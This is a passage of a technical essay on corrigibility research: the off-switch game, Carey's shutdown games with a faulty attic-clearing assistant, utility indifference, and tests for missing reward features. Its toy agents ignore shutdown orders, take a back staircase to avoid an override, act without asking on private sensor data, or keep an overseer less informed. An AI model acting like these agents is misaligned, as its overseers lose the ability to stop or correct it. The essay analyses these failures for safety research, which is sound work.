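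For the cautious assistant, the expected harm prevented is 0.1 × 0.95 × 20 = 1.9, and the expected benefit blocked is 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. For the confident assistant, the expected harm prevented is zero, and it would still be zero if she recognised harm every time.

False alarms can matter more than missed harms. If she missed half of all harmful actions but never stopped a good one, waiting would be worth 8 to the cautious assistant, more than the 7 it gets by acting. If she stopped every harmful action but also a quarter of the good ones, waiting would be worth only 6.75, so the assistant would bypass her.

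Wängberg and colleagues get their result by treating a person who errs as a perfectly rational player who wants the opposite of what is good for her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* objects that this is an artificial picture of human error. The objection is more about interpretation than about the math, because with only two options, any mistake means picking the worse one. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a similarly simplified game, in which the robot is unsure only whether the human will act rationally and whether she prefers the action to a shutdown.

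### How uncertain the agent has to be

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a formula that separates the advantages of waiting from its costs. It applies if the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

C is a correction, meaning the human overrides what the robot would have done alone. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so the human corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so the human corrects it by letting it go ahead. The term |μ| · Pr(C) is the expected loss from these corrections if they happened at random, since each would replace the robot's better option with one worth |μ| less on average.

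The other term measures how much the robot learns from her corrections. The slope of π, written π′, is how quickly she becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. If she tends to allow better actions, the average slope is positive. The formula multiplies this average by the variance σ² because her judgement is more useful to a robot that knows less about the action's value. If σ is zero, the robot has nothing to learn from her, so this term is zero and only the loss remains.

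The attic beliefs are not bell curves, but bell curves with the same means and standard deviations show how the terms trade off. The cautious assistant's belief has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 9, and the confident assistant's has a mean of 9.2 and a standard deviation of 2.4. The owner still errs 5% of the time, so π jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 at U = 0, and the average slope is 0.9 times the height of the bell curve at that point. This gives

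- for the cautious assistant: 81 × 0.0295 − 7 × 0.2465 ≈ 2.39 − 1.73 = 0.66
- for the confident assistant: 5.76 × 0.0001 − 9.2 × 0.0501 ≈ 0.0006 − 0.46 = −0.46

A bell curve extends to infinity in both directions, so the probability of harm is never zero. Even under the narrow curve it is about 0.006%. That would be enough to make Δ positive but tiny if the owner never erred. If the owner errs one time in twenty, it makes almost no difference, and the result matches that of the assistant who ruled out harm entirely.

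In their own calculations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human errs in the same way as in Milli and colleagues' model, with β again setting how erratic she is. She allows the action with probability π = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), so the average slope is E[π(1 − π)]/β. The slope is small if β is large, because her choices then hardly depend on U. It is also small if she would almost certainly make the same choice for any U the robot considers likely, in which case the robot learns little from seeing her make it.

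Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent too confident in its estimates will be difficult to correct. They also show why designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. In their example, a designer sells robots to customers with different preferences, and each robot gets a noisy indication of what its customer wants. The robots are most valuable when exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Uncertainty beyond that makes a robot more willing to wait but worse at picking an action to propose, and the loss is steeper when it has many actions to choose from.

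The way an agent learns can also remove its uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* simulated a robot that received 30 noisy comparisons between options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer to the human. Over 1,000 runs, the paper compared four ways of estimating the human's preferences. The robot never deferred when it kept only the most probable estimate, which the paper equates with using an ordinary neural network. The other three methods kept an approximate probability distribution and led to decisions similar to one another.

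The simulation illustrates the theory more than it tests it, because a robot with no uncertainty always loses by deferring to someone who errs. Keeping a distribution doesn't solve the problem of a wrong prior either. The confident attic assistant has a distribution over +10 and +2, and it still bypasses its owner. The paper leaves open whether designers could use what they know about human preferences to choose priors that favour deference.

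*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents in practice normally have settled goals and so lack the required uncertainty. It offers no proof and acknowledges rival views.

### When the human is not the only source

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by asking the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide.

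The cautious assistant could do this by disabling its switch and opening the boxes. If looking has no downside and resolves its uncertainty, this plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 8.45 for asking an owner who sometimes errs. The plan might turn out well for the owner too, because the assistant would find the letters and leave them alone. But this works only if the assistant recognises that the letters are valuable. If its formula lacked keepsakes, it could open every box and learn nothing about U, and its owner could no longer switch it off. An agent that keeps learning from any source may also become certain, and then it would have no reason to ask.

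### Repeated rounds and costly questions

The game ends after one decision, so a robot that shuts down gives up only the action it proposed. Freedman and Gleave (2022) let the game run for many rounds in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. In their version, the human can only tell the robot to shut down, and the robot has to carry out the order itself.

In a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, a robot proposes one action in the first round, and a perfectly rational human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that this action is bad, but it thinks the other action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 each time it is performed. If it shuts down, it earns 0 from then on. If it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and then asks about the other action, it has a 50% chance of earning 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds, or 49.5 on average. It therefore ignores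 the order, even though it has learned from it that the first action is bad.

Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but lets the robot stay on. A rational human would then order a shutdown only if no available action was worth taking, and a robot that knew this would gain nothing by disobeying. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead has the human send a separate shutdown command alongside her preferences, as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task.

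Longer games also make human error more likely. A robot with many rounds ahead may propose a whole plan, and people judge a long plan less reliably than a single step. If the robot knows this, it will give less weight to the human's objections. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking her only about small steps that she can easily assess, but then the number of questions grows with the number of rounds.

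Questions take up people's time, so the robot should ask only if Δ is greater than the loss from asking. The cautious attic assistant would stop asking if that loss were more than 1.45. Even with an owner who never erred, the limit would be only 2. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* finds that if asking causes any loss, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

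It isn't obvious that a robot should ask more often than this. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that checks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. It would never do anything unwanted, but it would be so annoying that it would be practically useless. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) build the burden of interaction into a repeated game that includes the off-switch game as a special case. However, their agent learns when to ask from rewards and penalties rather than from uncertainty about what the human wants.

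Freedman and Gleave argue that the failures they found may be mild. Their disobedient robots typically pause, seek more information or fall back on a cautious action, and are unlikely to do what the human has just rejected. They propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and working out how much is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

This fairly describes the robot in the 100-round game, which disobeyed the order to shut down but dropped the action she objected to. But that robot had a correct model, and her answer changed its estimate. The confident attic assistant still expects 9.2 after she presses the switch, so it keeps doing what she tried to stop. Nothing in its beliefs gives it a reason to pause or to take a milder action instead.

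### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant and the robot knows less. An actual robot may have sensors its owner lacks or have read documents its owner hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a robot can then have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human, even if both want the same thing and neither has a mistaken belief.

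In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
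| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide without knowing what kind of code she is approving. The average payoff is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The pair earns an average of 1 over all four cases.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. Legacy code earns an average of 1 across the two versions. When the assistant asks, she can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which earns an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that no other pair of strategies earns more. The assistant sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which loses 1. She would have prevented this if she had known.

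If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had written, she could allow only the two good combinations, and the average payoff would be 2. More generally, if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal strategy in which it always waits. The same is true if the agent knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, as in the original game. But if the human knows nothing useful that the agent doesn't, there is an optimal strategy in which it never waits.

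Between these extremes, apparently sensible remedies can backfire. Garber and colleagues give a variant with three equally likely versions, in which the code is of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always waiting. She then allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, the assistant does best by running type A without asking and waiting with type B, for an average of 4/3. She can then infer from being asked that the code is type B, and because she sees the full number, she can allow it on version 1.1 and refuse it on version 1.0. If the assistant waited with both types, she would lose that clue and the average would fall to 7/6. Here, the assistant defers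 to her less when she is better informed.

Giving the agent less information, or letting it send the human a limited message, can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether such cases are common outside constructed examples.

Garber and colleagues argue that a bypass can be objectionable even when it raises the human's own payoff, because the payoff in the game may not capture everything she cares about. This applies to a value-learning agent with a faulty reward formula, since the strategy that is optimal according to the formula may bypass the only person who could point out what is missing from it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the partially observable game so that the agent has a small set of specified reward functions that are sufficient to make it corrigible.

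Garber and colleagues also consider a human who draws no conclusion from the fact that the agent has asked her. Giving her more information can lower the payoff, so an agent that chooses what she sees may have a reason to keep her less informed. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) examines the loss in payoff from having this kind of human in a game where she can intervene only if the agent asks.

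A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a top shelf at high speed, and its sensors show that the shelf bracket is giving way. The operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of such a hazard. The move is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she expects an average of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead. The robot predicts that she would say yes. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the decision, so the robot makes the move without asking, even though its sensor readings indicate that this will probably bring down the stack.

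If she and the robot both understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard, the question alone would lower her estimate from 49 to −840, and she would stop the robot. The robot gives only a 50% probability that she minds hazards. Even so, asking after it has found one would be worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average, and would remain worthwhile as long as that probability was above about 12%.

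Over repeated rounds, enough accidents may lead her to suspect the robot. The robot can also ask in the first round, when she still ignores what the question means and her "go ahead" is useless, so that she takes its questions seriously from the next round on. Tong shows that this is better than never asking, provided the robot gives a slightly higher probability to her minding. That probability must be at least about 13% if the robot values each round at nine-tenths of the one before. Tong doesn't establish whether asking early is also better than letting her learn from the accidents.

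## A sign error in the reward function: Carey's shutdown games

In the off-switch game, the robot's belief about the value of its action matches the distribution that value is drawn from. Carey built seven small games to show what can happen when the two don't match because a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the reward formula. Almost everything else works as intended. The agent updates by Bayes' rule from the right prior over θ, and the human knows exactly what she wants.

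### The game without a button

Carey states his games in symbols, but the attic assistant can stand in for the agent. It can sweep the yard, which is always worth 1 to its owner, or clear the attic, which is worth 2 − 52θ. The reward parameter θ is 1 if she treasures what is in the boxes and 0 if she doesn't, and the two are equally likely. Clearing the attic is therefore worth either −50 or 2.

Nine out of ten assistants have this formula. In the tenth, whatever θ is, the programmers have written 2 + 52θ, so the assistant values clearing the attic at 54 if she treasures the boxes. It doesn't account for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

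The owner orders one of the two jobs, and the assistant then decides which to do. It assumes that she sometimes slips and picks an order at random, as in the office example, and that the probability of this, ε, is below 0.01. If ε were 0.01, she would give the wrong order 0.5% of the time.

An assistant with the correct formula follows her orders. If p is its probability that θ is 1, its expected value for clearing the attic is 2 − 52p, which exceeds 1 only if p is below 1/52, or about 1.9%. Before any order, p is 50% and that value is −24. An order to clear the attic lowers p to 0.5% and raises the value to 1.74, so the assistant clears it. An order to sweep the yard raises p to 99.5%, so the assistant sweeps it.

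The faulty assistant expects 1 from sweeping the yard and either 2 or 54 from clearing the attic, depending on θ. Clearing the attic looks better to it in both cases, so it treats an order to sweep as a slip, which is equally likely under both values of θ. The order multiplies the odds between the two values by 0.005/0.005 = 1, so the assistant still gives each a probability of 50% and expects 28 from clearing the attic. Carey points out that its beliefs about θ wouldn't affect this preference anyway. Even if it became certain that θ was 0, it would expect 2 from the attic and only 1 from the yard.

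Milli and colleagues had already proved a general version of this. A robot that acts on an estimate of θ can follow an order only if some available value of θ makes the ordered action best. No value makes sweeping the yard best under 2 + 52θ.

If the owner always orders what she really wants, there are four cases:

| Formula | θ | Probability | Order | What the assistant does | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
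| Correct | 0 | 45% | Clear | Clears | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | Sweep | Sweeps | 1 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5% | Clear | Clears | 2 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | Sweep | Clears | −50 |

The average is 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.1 − 2.5 = −1.05. No other way of giving orders does better, because each row already shows the most she can get from that assistant. Carey's shorter argument is that the last case alone contributes −2.5, and the other 95% of cases can't make up for it because she can never get more than 2. She would be better off with no assistant, which would be worth 0.

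### A shutdown order and an override

Clearing the attic takes two steps. The assistant first brings the boxes down to the hall, which is worth nothing in itself, and then takes them to the skip. In the next game, the owner can order a shutdown while the boxes are in the hall. Shutting down is worth 0, so if she treasures the boxes, a shutdown would save her from losing 50.

The faulty assistant takes the boxes to the skip anyway. By its formula, carrying on is worth at least 2 and a shutdown 0, so it has no reason to think she could want a shutdown. She can give three different orders in the hall, so it expects her to order a shutdown by mistake about 0.33% of the time, again whatever θ is. The order therefore doesn't change its beliefs, and the best she can get is still −1.05. This violates Soares and colleagues' first condition for corrigibility, that an agent shuts down if someone presses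 the button.

This assistant interprets an order to sweep the yard followed by an order to shut down as two slips by the owner, which it expects in about one game in 60,000. An owner who means what she says gives this pair of orders in one game in 20.

Carey then considers a version in which the programmers hard-code the assistant to shut down when the human orders it to. The assistant uses its reward formula for everything else. The human can now always order it to sweep the yard. An assistant with the correct formula obeys, which is worth 1 to her. If boxes appear in the hall, she knows that the assistant is faulty and shuts it down, which is worth 0. The expected value of this policy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

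Carey needs to show only one policy with a positive value, but the human has a better one than this. If she orders what she really wants and uses the shutdown order only when θ is 1, she gets an average of 1.45. That is 2.5 more than before, because the override prevents the loss of 50 in 5% of games. She no longer has to change the assistant's beliefs, even though they are still wrong.

### A way around the button

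The override works as long as the boxes have to come through the hall. In the next game, the assistant can also take them down a back staircase, where she can't stop it.

The faulty assistant expects 28 from clearing the attic by either route. If it goes through the hall, she might order a shutdown by mistake, and it would have to obey. With four possible orders, the probability of this is 0.01/4 = 0.25%, so going through the hall lowers its expected reward by 0.0025 × 28 = 0.07, and it takes the back stairs instead. She again loses 50 if she treasures the boxes, and the best average she can get returns to −1.05.

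Without the override, the assistant would have had no reason to avoid the hall, because it could have ignored her there. Soares and colleagues had warned against building a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot. They compared this to finding that a toaster design burns bread and adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

Carey doesn't discuss what an assistant with the correct formula does in this game, but his assumptions imply that it prefers the hall. After an order to clear the attic, it still assigns a probability of at least 1 in 300 to θ being 1. In that case, she would almost certainly stop it in the hall and prevent a loss of 50, so the hall is worth more than 0.16 to it. The expected loss from her mistaken shutdown orders is only 0.0025 × 2 = 0.005, so the assistant goes where she can use the shutdown button, even though this assistant hardly needs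 one.

According to Carey, the game violates two conditions. The agent has an incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button, and it has no incentive to make sure the agents it builds obey shutdown commands. The second violation follows if the back stairs stand for a change to the agent itself. An agent might remove the parts that carry out a shutdown or build a successor without them.

### Paying the agent to shut down

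The designers could try to make the hall more attractive. Carey first gives the assistant a reward of 100 for shutting down, while shutdown is still worth 0 to the owner. Nothing else earns a reward above 54, even under the faulty formula. Every assistant therefore brings the boxes to the hall and switches itself off, including the nine out of ten that have no fault.

The game is now worth 0. She no longer loses 50, but she gains nothing from having bought the assistant. This violates the third condition, that an agent should have no incentive to press its own button. It also violates the fifth, which Carey leaves off his list, that the agent should pursue its normal goal as long as nobody presses the button.

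Carey tests only a reward of 100 for shutting down, but no other fixed reward would work either. If the reward is 2 or less, then under the faulty formula shutting down is never better than clearing the attic, and the faulty assistant takes the back stairs as before. If the reward is more than 2, an assistant with the correct formula gets more reward by switching itself off than by doing either job.

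Soares and colleagues prove two theorems of this kind. An agent will give up some reward to make a press of the shutdown button less likely, if it can, when the reward for shutting down is low enough, and to make a press more likely when that reward is high enough. They worry most about an agent that has an incentive to be shut down but can't press the button itself. Such an agent might do harm on purpose so that someone presses the button.

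Carey's assistant can switch itself off in the hall, so it has no need to provoke its owner. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends agents that want to shut down, partly on these grounds. It argues that an agent with access to its own off button would push it, and that one that worked out how to escape human control would shut down instead of doing harm.

### Compensation and a difference of 0.02

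A fixed reward fails because the two kinds of assistant expect different rewards from clearing the attic. Carey's other patch is utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010. The designers give the agent a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have expected from carrying on, so that it neither seeks nor avoids the button.

Carey tries what he calls a very naive version, in which the payment is what the assistant expects once it has reached the hall. For the faulty assistant this is 2 + 52θ, or 28 on average. A mistaken shutdown order no longer costs it anything, so its choice of route depends on whatever small differences remain. Carey sets these differences at 0.01:

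- If the back stairs cost 0.01, the faulty assistant expects 27.99 that way and 28 through the hall. It goes through the hall and the owner can shut it down, so her policy of always ordering it to sweep the yard is worth 0.9 again.
- If the back stairs gain it 0.01, it expects 28.01 that way and avoids the hall. The best the owner can get is −1.05.

A cost of 0.01 and a gain of 0.01 are equally trivial, but which one applies determines whether she is better off with the assistant. Carey thinks a gain is just as realistic as a cost. For example, an AI system might find another use for the shutdown button's hardware or computing resources. The game with the gain violates the same two conditions as the game in which the assistant first used the back stairs.

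The designers could raise the payment to 28.01 to match the most the assistant could get by avoiding the hall. But the assistant would then be indifferent between the two, and an indifferent agent's behaviour is often undefined. They could tell it to break ties by obeying the human, but Carey rejects this too and leaves the problem unsolved. The agent would be indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative wherever it could shut down, so it would always defer, which defeats the purpose of letting it make decisions.

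The standard method of utility indifference would also fail the attic game, so the failure is not just a product of Carey's crude version. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard. The agent should want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself, and should not want to prevent or cause a press. But Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, find a similar weakness in the standard method, which makes the agent choose its early actions as if a shutdown instruction could never come. Such an agent has no wish to influence the human's instruction, but it also doesn't prepare to obey one. In the attic game, it would choose the back stairs, worth 28.01, over the hall, worth 28.

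### Why the earlier theorems do not apply

Milli and colleagues defined the autonomy advantage as the extra reward a robot can expect from acting on its own estimate instead of following orders. They proved that this advantage is never negative for a robot that acts on the correct posterior. The faulty assistant's posterior is incorrect because it is based on a formula that gives the wrong reward when θ is 1.

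In the game without a button, the assistant's estimate of its autonomy advantage can be far from the true value. The assistant thinks its owner mistakenly orders it to sweep the yard 0.5% of the time and that it gains 28 − 1 = 27 by ignoring her when she does, so it estimates the advantage at about 0.14. But if she orders what she really wants, she asks for the yard half the time and loses 51 whenever the assistant ignores her, so the true advantage is −25.5. Milli and colleagues call this outcome "rebellion regret".

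The off-switch theorem does not help here because it guarantees a positive incentive to wait only if the robot assigns some probability to its action being harmful, and the faulty assistant assigns zero. The assistant's incentive to wait would be zero with an owner who never erred, and it is −0.07 with the fallible owner it expects.

Carey's games are therefore consistent with both theorems, but they show that neither protects an owner whose assistant has the wrong reward formula. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't claim otherwise, and they listed the effects of a misspecified model among the questions for future work.

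### The right formula with a wrong prior

Carey says that, with a trivial change to his games, a wrong prior would cause the same problems, but he doesn't work out an example. The derivation below is for the game without a button. It uses his payoffs and his model of human error, with ε at its limit of 0.01.

Suppose an assistant has the correct formula, 2 − 52θ, but its designers were far too confident that people don't treasure old boxes. Let p be its prior probability that θ is 1. An order to sweep the yard has a probability of 0.995 if θ is 1 and 0.005 if θ is 0, so it multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 199. The assistant sweeps only if the probability then exceeds 1/52, which is the same as odds of 1 to 51. It ignores the order if

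199 · p/(1 − p) < 1/51

which means that p is below 1/10,150, or about 1 in 10,000. If one assistant in ten has such a prior and the rest have the right one, the owner does exactly as badly as in the table. She loses 50 in 5% of games and averages −1.05.

That is a big mistake for designers to make, because the true probability is one half. But a smaller mistake is enough if the assistant thinks its owner gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The order then multiplies the odds by only 9, and the assistant ignores it if p is below 1 in 460. With ε at 0.001, p would have to be below about 1 in 100,000.

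Another difference from the assistant with the sign error is that a shutdown order can stop this one. Suppose that p is one in a million, and that she can order a shutdown in the hall but can't enforce it. The assistant ignores the order to sweep the yard and brings the boxes down. She then orders a shutdown, which is about 298 times as likely if θ is 1, because she would want one only in that case. Together, the two orders raise the probability that θ is 1 to about 5.6%. The assistant now expects −0.9 from carrying on and 0 from a shutdown, so it shuts down.

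If p were one in ten million, the two orders would raise the probability to only 0.6%, and the assistant would carry on to the skip. A second shutdown order would stop it if the game allowed one and the assistant treated her errors as independent. No number of orders would stop the assistant with the sign error, or one whose prior for θ = 1 was zero.

Carey and Everitt later summarised the objection by saying that assistance-game agents may ignore instructions if they have an inaccurate prior. This includes the sign error, which amounts to giving the correct formula a prior of zero. The owner can correct the assistant only if its prior for the correct formula is above zero and it gives her time to repeat her orders.

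### Whether the objection proves too much

Someone who favours value learning could reply that any method fails if its designers build it wrongly. A bridge falls down if the engineer gets a sign wrong, and nobody takes this as an objection to engineering. On this view, Carey has found a bug that the designers should fix.

Carey answers that a shutdown button exists for this case. It is meant to stop the system when every other safeguard has failed, perhaps while the system is ignoring its operators. A button that works only when the reward formula and the prior are correct works only when the owner is least likely to need it. In his first games, the assistants with the correct formula never do anything the owner would want to stop.

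This answer is right about what a button is for, but it leaves open how much of the system has to work before the button does. Carey accepts that some part must. He objects to a button that depends on there being no critical error in the prior, in the reward formula or in the way the agent sorts its actions into types. (He gives a separate example of an agent that confuses two different actions.) He would rather have it depend on a small, simple shutdown module, with code that programmers could ideally verify rigorously. He sets three requirements, which should hold even if the reward formula, the prior or the set of available actions is wrong:

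1. The module watches for shutdown commands and can override the agent's actions.
2. The agent has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The agent has some small incentive to keep it.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Carey's results, makes the same case for AI systems in general. Even a system that learns its reward needs further safeguards, and the hope is that building it in separate modules will provide them.

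Carey's games show why the first requirement isn't enough. The override met it, and gave the owner a positive average until the assistant found the back stairs. The third requirement might take little to meet, since a penalty of just 0.01 for using the back stairs kept the faulty assistant in the hall in one game. But that penalty was a lucky feature of the house, and the designers would have to guarantee something like it for every route an agent might discover, including routes they hadn't thought of.

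Also, the second and third requirements concern the incentives of the rest of the agent, not the module, and the rest of the agent is the part that may contain the error. Programmers could verify every line of the shutdown code and still not know whether the agent had a reason to avoid it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe a system that met all three requirements within an assistance game, but he didn't describe one. Carey and Everitt reported in 2023 that no existing method gave agents an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

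### How much depends on the numbers

Carey chose his payoffs and probabilities by hand, and some of his results depend on them. An owner who orders what she really wants gets an average of 1.5 from an assistant with the correct formula and −24 from a faulty one. If a fraction f of assistants are faulty, her average in the game without a button is 1.5 − 25.5f. This is negative at Carey's 10% but positive below about 5.9%. At 5%, she would be better off with an assistant than without one, although she would still lose 50 in one game out of 40.

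The faulty assistant ignores the order to sweep the yard whenever its formula makes clearing the attic look better at every value of θ, regardless of how common the fault is. One such case refutes the claim that uncertainty about the reward always makes an agent accept a shutdown, but it can't show how often designers would make such an error or how much harm would follow. Carey argues that errors of some kind are realistic, but he assumes the 10% figure rather than estimating it.

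The example also depends on which values θ can take. If θ were −1, the faulty formula would give 2 − 52 = −50, the true value of clearing the attic to an owner who treasures the boxes. Suppose the designers had given −1 a prior probability of 1% and divided the rest equally between 0 and 1. One of the faulty assistant's hypotheses would then have explained an order to sweep the yard. The order would have raised the probability of −1 to about 67% and lowered the expected value of clearing the attic from about 27 to −24, so the assistant would have swept the yard.

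The agent would have learned the wrong value of θ, but that error would have cancelled out the sign error. The errors can cancel because the reward function still contains a term for how the human feels about the boxes. If the programmers had left that term out, no value of θ could have made up for it.

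## Missing variables: what the agent infers and whether it can notice

An assistant that has no term for keepsakes does more than overlook them. It attributes their effects to whatever it can measure.

Suppose the owner rates every clearing job afterwards, and her rating is x₁ − 3x₂. Here x₁ is the floor space the job freed, in square metres, and x₂ is the number of keepsakes it destroyed. The assistant sees only x₁. In the rooms it has cleared so far, x₂ averaged half of x₁, so a job that freed 10 square metres typically destroyed five keepsakes and earned a rating of 10 − 15 = −5. The assistant looks for a weight w that brings w·x₁ as close as possible to her ratings. On average these are

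x₁ − 3 · (x₁/2) = (1 − 1.5) · x₁ = −0.5x₁

The agent therefore learns a weight of −0.5 and concludes that she dislikes free floor space, although her true weight is 1. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The error, −1.5, is the missing variable's weight times its average rise per unit of the visible variable.

In rooms like the ones it has already cleared, the assistant's predictions are right on average. They go wrong where the number of keepsakes is not in the usual proportion to the floor space. The garage holds 10 square metres of junk and no keepsakes, so she would rate clearing it at 10. The assistant expects −5, so it leaves the junk there. A shoebox on a shelf holds 20 family photographs and takes up no floor space. She would rate throwing it out at −60, but the assistant expects 0.

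More ratings from similar rooms would only make the assistant more confident in −0.5, because that is its best-fitting hypothesis. The value it learns for floor space depends on the rooms it worked in. If they had held one keepsake for every five square metres, it would have learned 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and cleared everything.

The assistant might notice something is wrong if the number of keepsakes varied a lot between rooms of the same size, because her ratings would scatter widely around its predictions. But if every room had held exactly one keepsake per two square metres, the formula −0.5x₁ would have predicted every rating perfectly, and the assistant could not have detected the missing term from the data.

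### Orders that no weights can explain

Missing features also affect whether a robot obeys, because it follows an order only if the ordered action is best under some θ available to it. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions, with feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Suppose the robot can turn the heating and lights both up a notch, turn both down a notch, or leave them alone. Turning them up is worth θ₁ + θ₂, turning them down is worth −(θ₁ + θ₂), and leaving them alone is worth 0. Turning them up is best if the sum of the weights is positive, turning them down is best if it is negative, and all three options are equally good if it is zero. Since no weights make leaving them alone the single best choice, the robot has no reason to follow her order to leave them alone, however often she repeats it.

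A person who likes the room as it is would give that order every day, but the robot has no feature for change itself. Suppose the designers add one that equals 1 for turning things up or down and 0 for leaving them alone. A weight of −1 on this feature and 0 on the others makes the three actions worth −1, 0 and −1, so her order makes sense. A shutdown can be a middle option of this kind, and a robot without the needed feature then ignores the order to shut down, as Carey's faulty assistant did.

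Milli and colleagues simulated a robot with too few or too many features. They drew the human's weights from a bell curve at the start of each run, and drew the features of the available actions in the same way at every step. There were ten actions and ten features, and the human was noisily rational with β = 2. The robot used no prior and estimated θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that made the orders so far most probable.

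Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than a robot with the right model, and still eventually reached the maximum autonomy advantage. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have. Their autonomy advantage could be negative, in which case the human would have been better off with a robot that simply followed orders.

The likely reason is that a robot with missing features can't represent some of the human's reasons, so orders based on them look like mistakes. Surplus features have the opposite effect because the robot takes the latest order into account in its estimate, and having more weights to adjust makes it easier to find a combination that makes that order best.

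In these simulations the features are independent of one another, unlike floor space and keepsakes. The robot therefore learns the right relative weights for the features it has, and loses reward only by ignoring the rest. The settings are simple enough that this loss can be calculated. A robot that lacks five of the ten features, and has learned everything it can about the other five, gets about 69% of the reward from the best actions. A person whose own orders do better than that should want it to obey. A robot that lacks only one feature gets about 95%.

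The 95% depends on all ten weights coming from the same distribution. Keepsakes may matter more to the attic's owner than everything else in the formula combined.

### A test after ten orders

Milli and colleagues use a property of the maximum-likelihood estimate to detect missing features. A robot that relies on this estimate follows the first order it receives if any weights θ make the ordered action best, provided the designers cap the size of the weights at some large number. If the robot would refuse a first order, its features can't explain that order.

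The test works as follows:

1. The robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever it expects from them.
2. For each order, it computes the θ it would have estimated from that order alone, and checks whether this θ makes the ordered action best.
3. If nearly all ten orders pass, the robot starts acting on its own estimate of θ, based on all the orders so far. Otherwise it obeys from then on.

In the simulations, the robot with this test did better than the one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

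The test catches large gaps more easily than small ones. A robot that sees one feature out of ten can explain only orders for the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature, so it will usually fail. A robot that sees nine always passes, because it can explain an order for any of the ten actions. To this robot, the actions are ten random points in nine dimensions. These points are the corners of a solid, as three points in a plane are the corners of a triangle, and each corner lies furthest out in some direction. So for each action, some set of nine weights makes it the best.

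In the simulations, the test's failure to detect one missing feature does little harm, because a robot without that feature loses only about 5%. But the test would be just as likely to pass a robot that was missing the most important feature.

Carey objects that the test relies on parts of the model that may be wrong. In his counterexample, a human chooses at each step between a better action, a⁺, and a worse one, a⁻. The robot's model treats both as a single action, a, and whenever the robot decides to perform a, it performs a⁻. The human keeps ordering a⁺. The robot sees a long series of orders for a, all of which it can explain, so it passes the test and then performs a⁻ for as long as it runs.

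Carey adds that a⁺ could be the act of shutting down. For example, a robot might treat "switch off" and "pause until the way is clear" as the same action, "stop", which it carries out by pausing. If its owner tells it ten times to switch off, it records ten orders to stop, all of which fit its model perfectly. It will then pause whenever she wants it off, and later carry on. Adding terms to its reward formula would not help, because the robot records both orders as "stop" before it starts to interpret them.

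He concludes more generally that an agent protected against some kinds of misspecification remains incorrigible under the others. This is a fair objection to treating the test as a guarantee, but the test is still an easy precaution, since the robot only has to obey ten orders before it acts on its own judgment.

### A push that means something else

A robot could also check each human input as it arrives. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this with a robot arm that people correct by pushing. A woman wants the arm to carry a cup further from her body, so she pushes the arm away. The arm's reward model includes the cup's height above the table but not its distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the cup a little, and the arm infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

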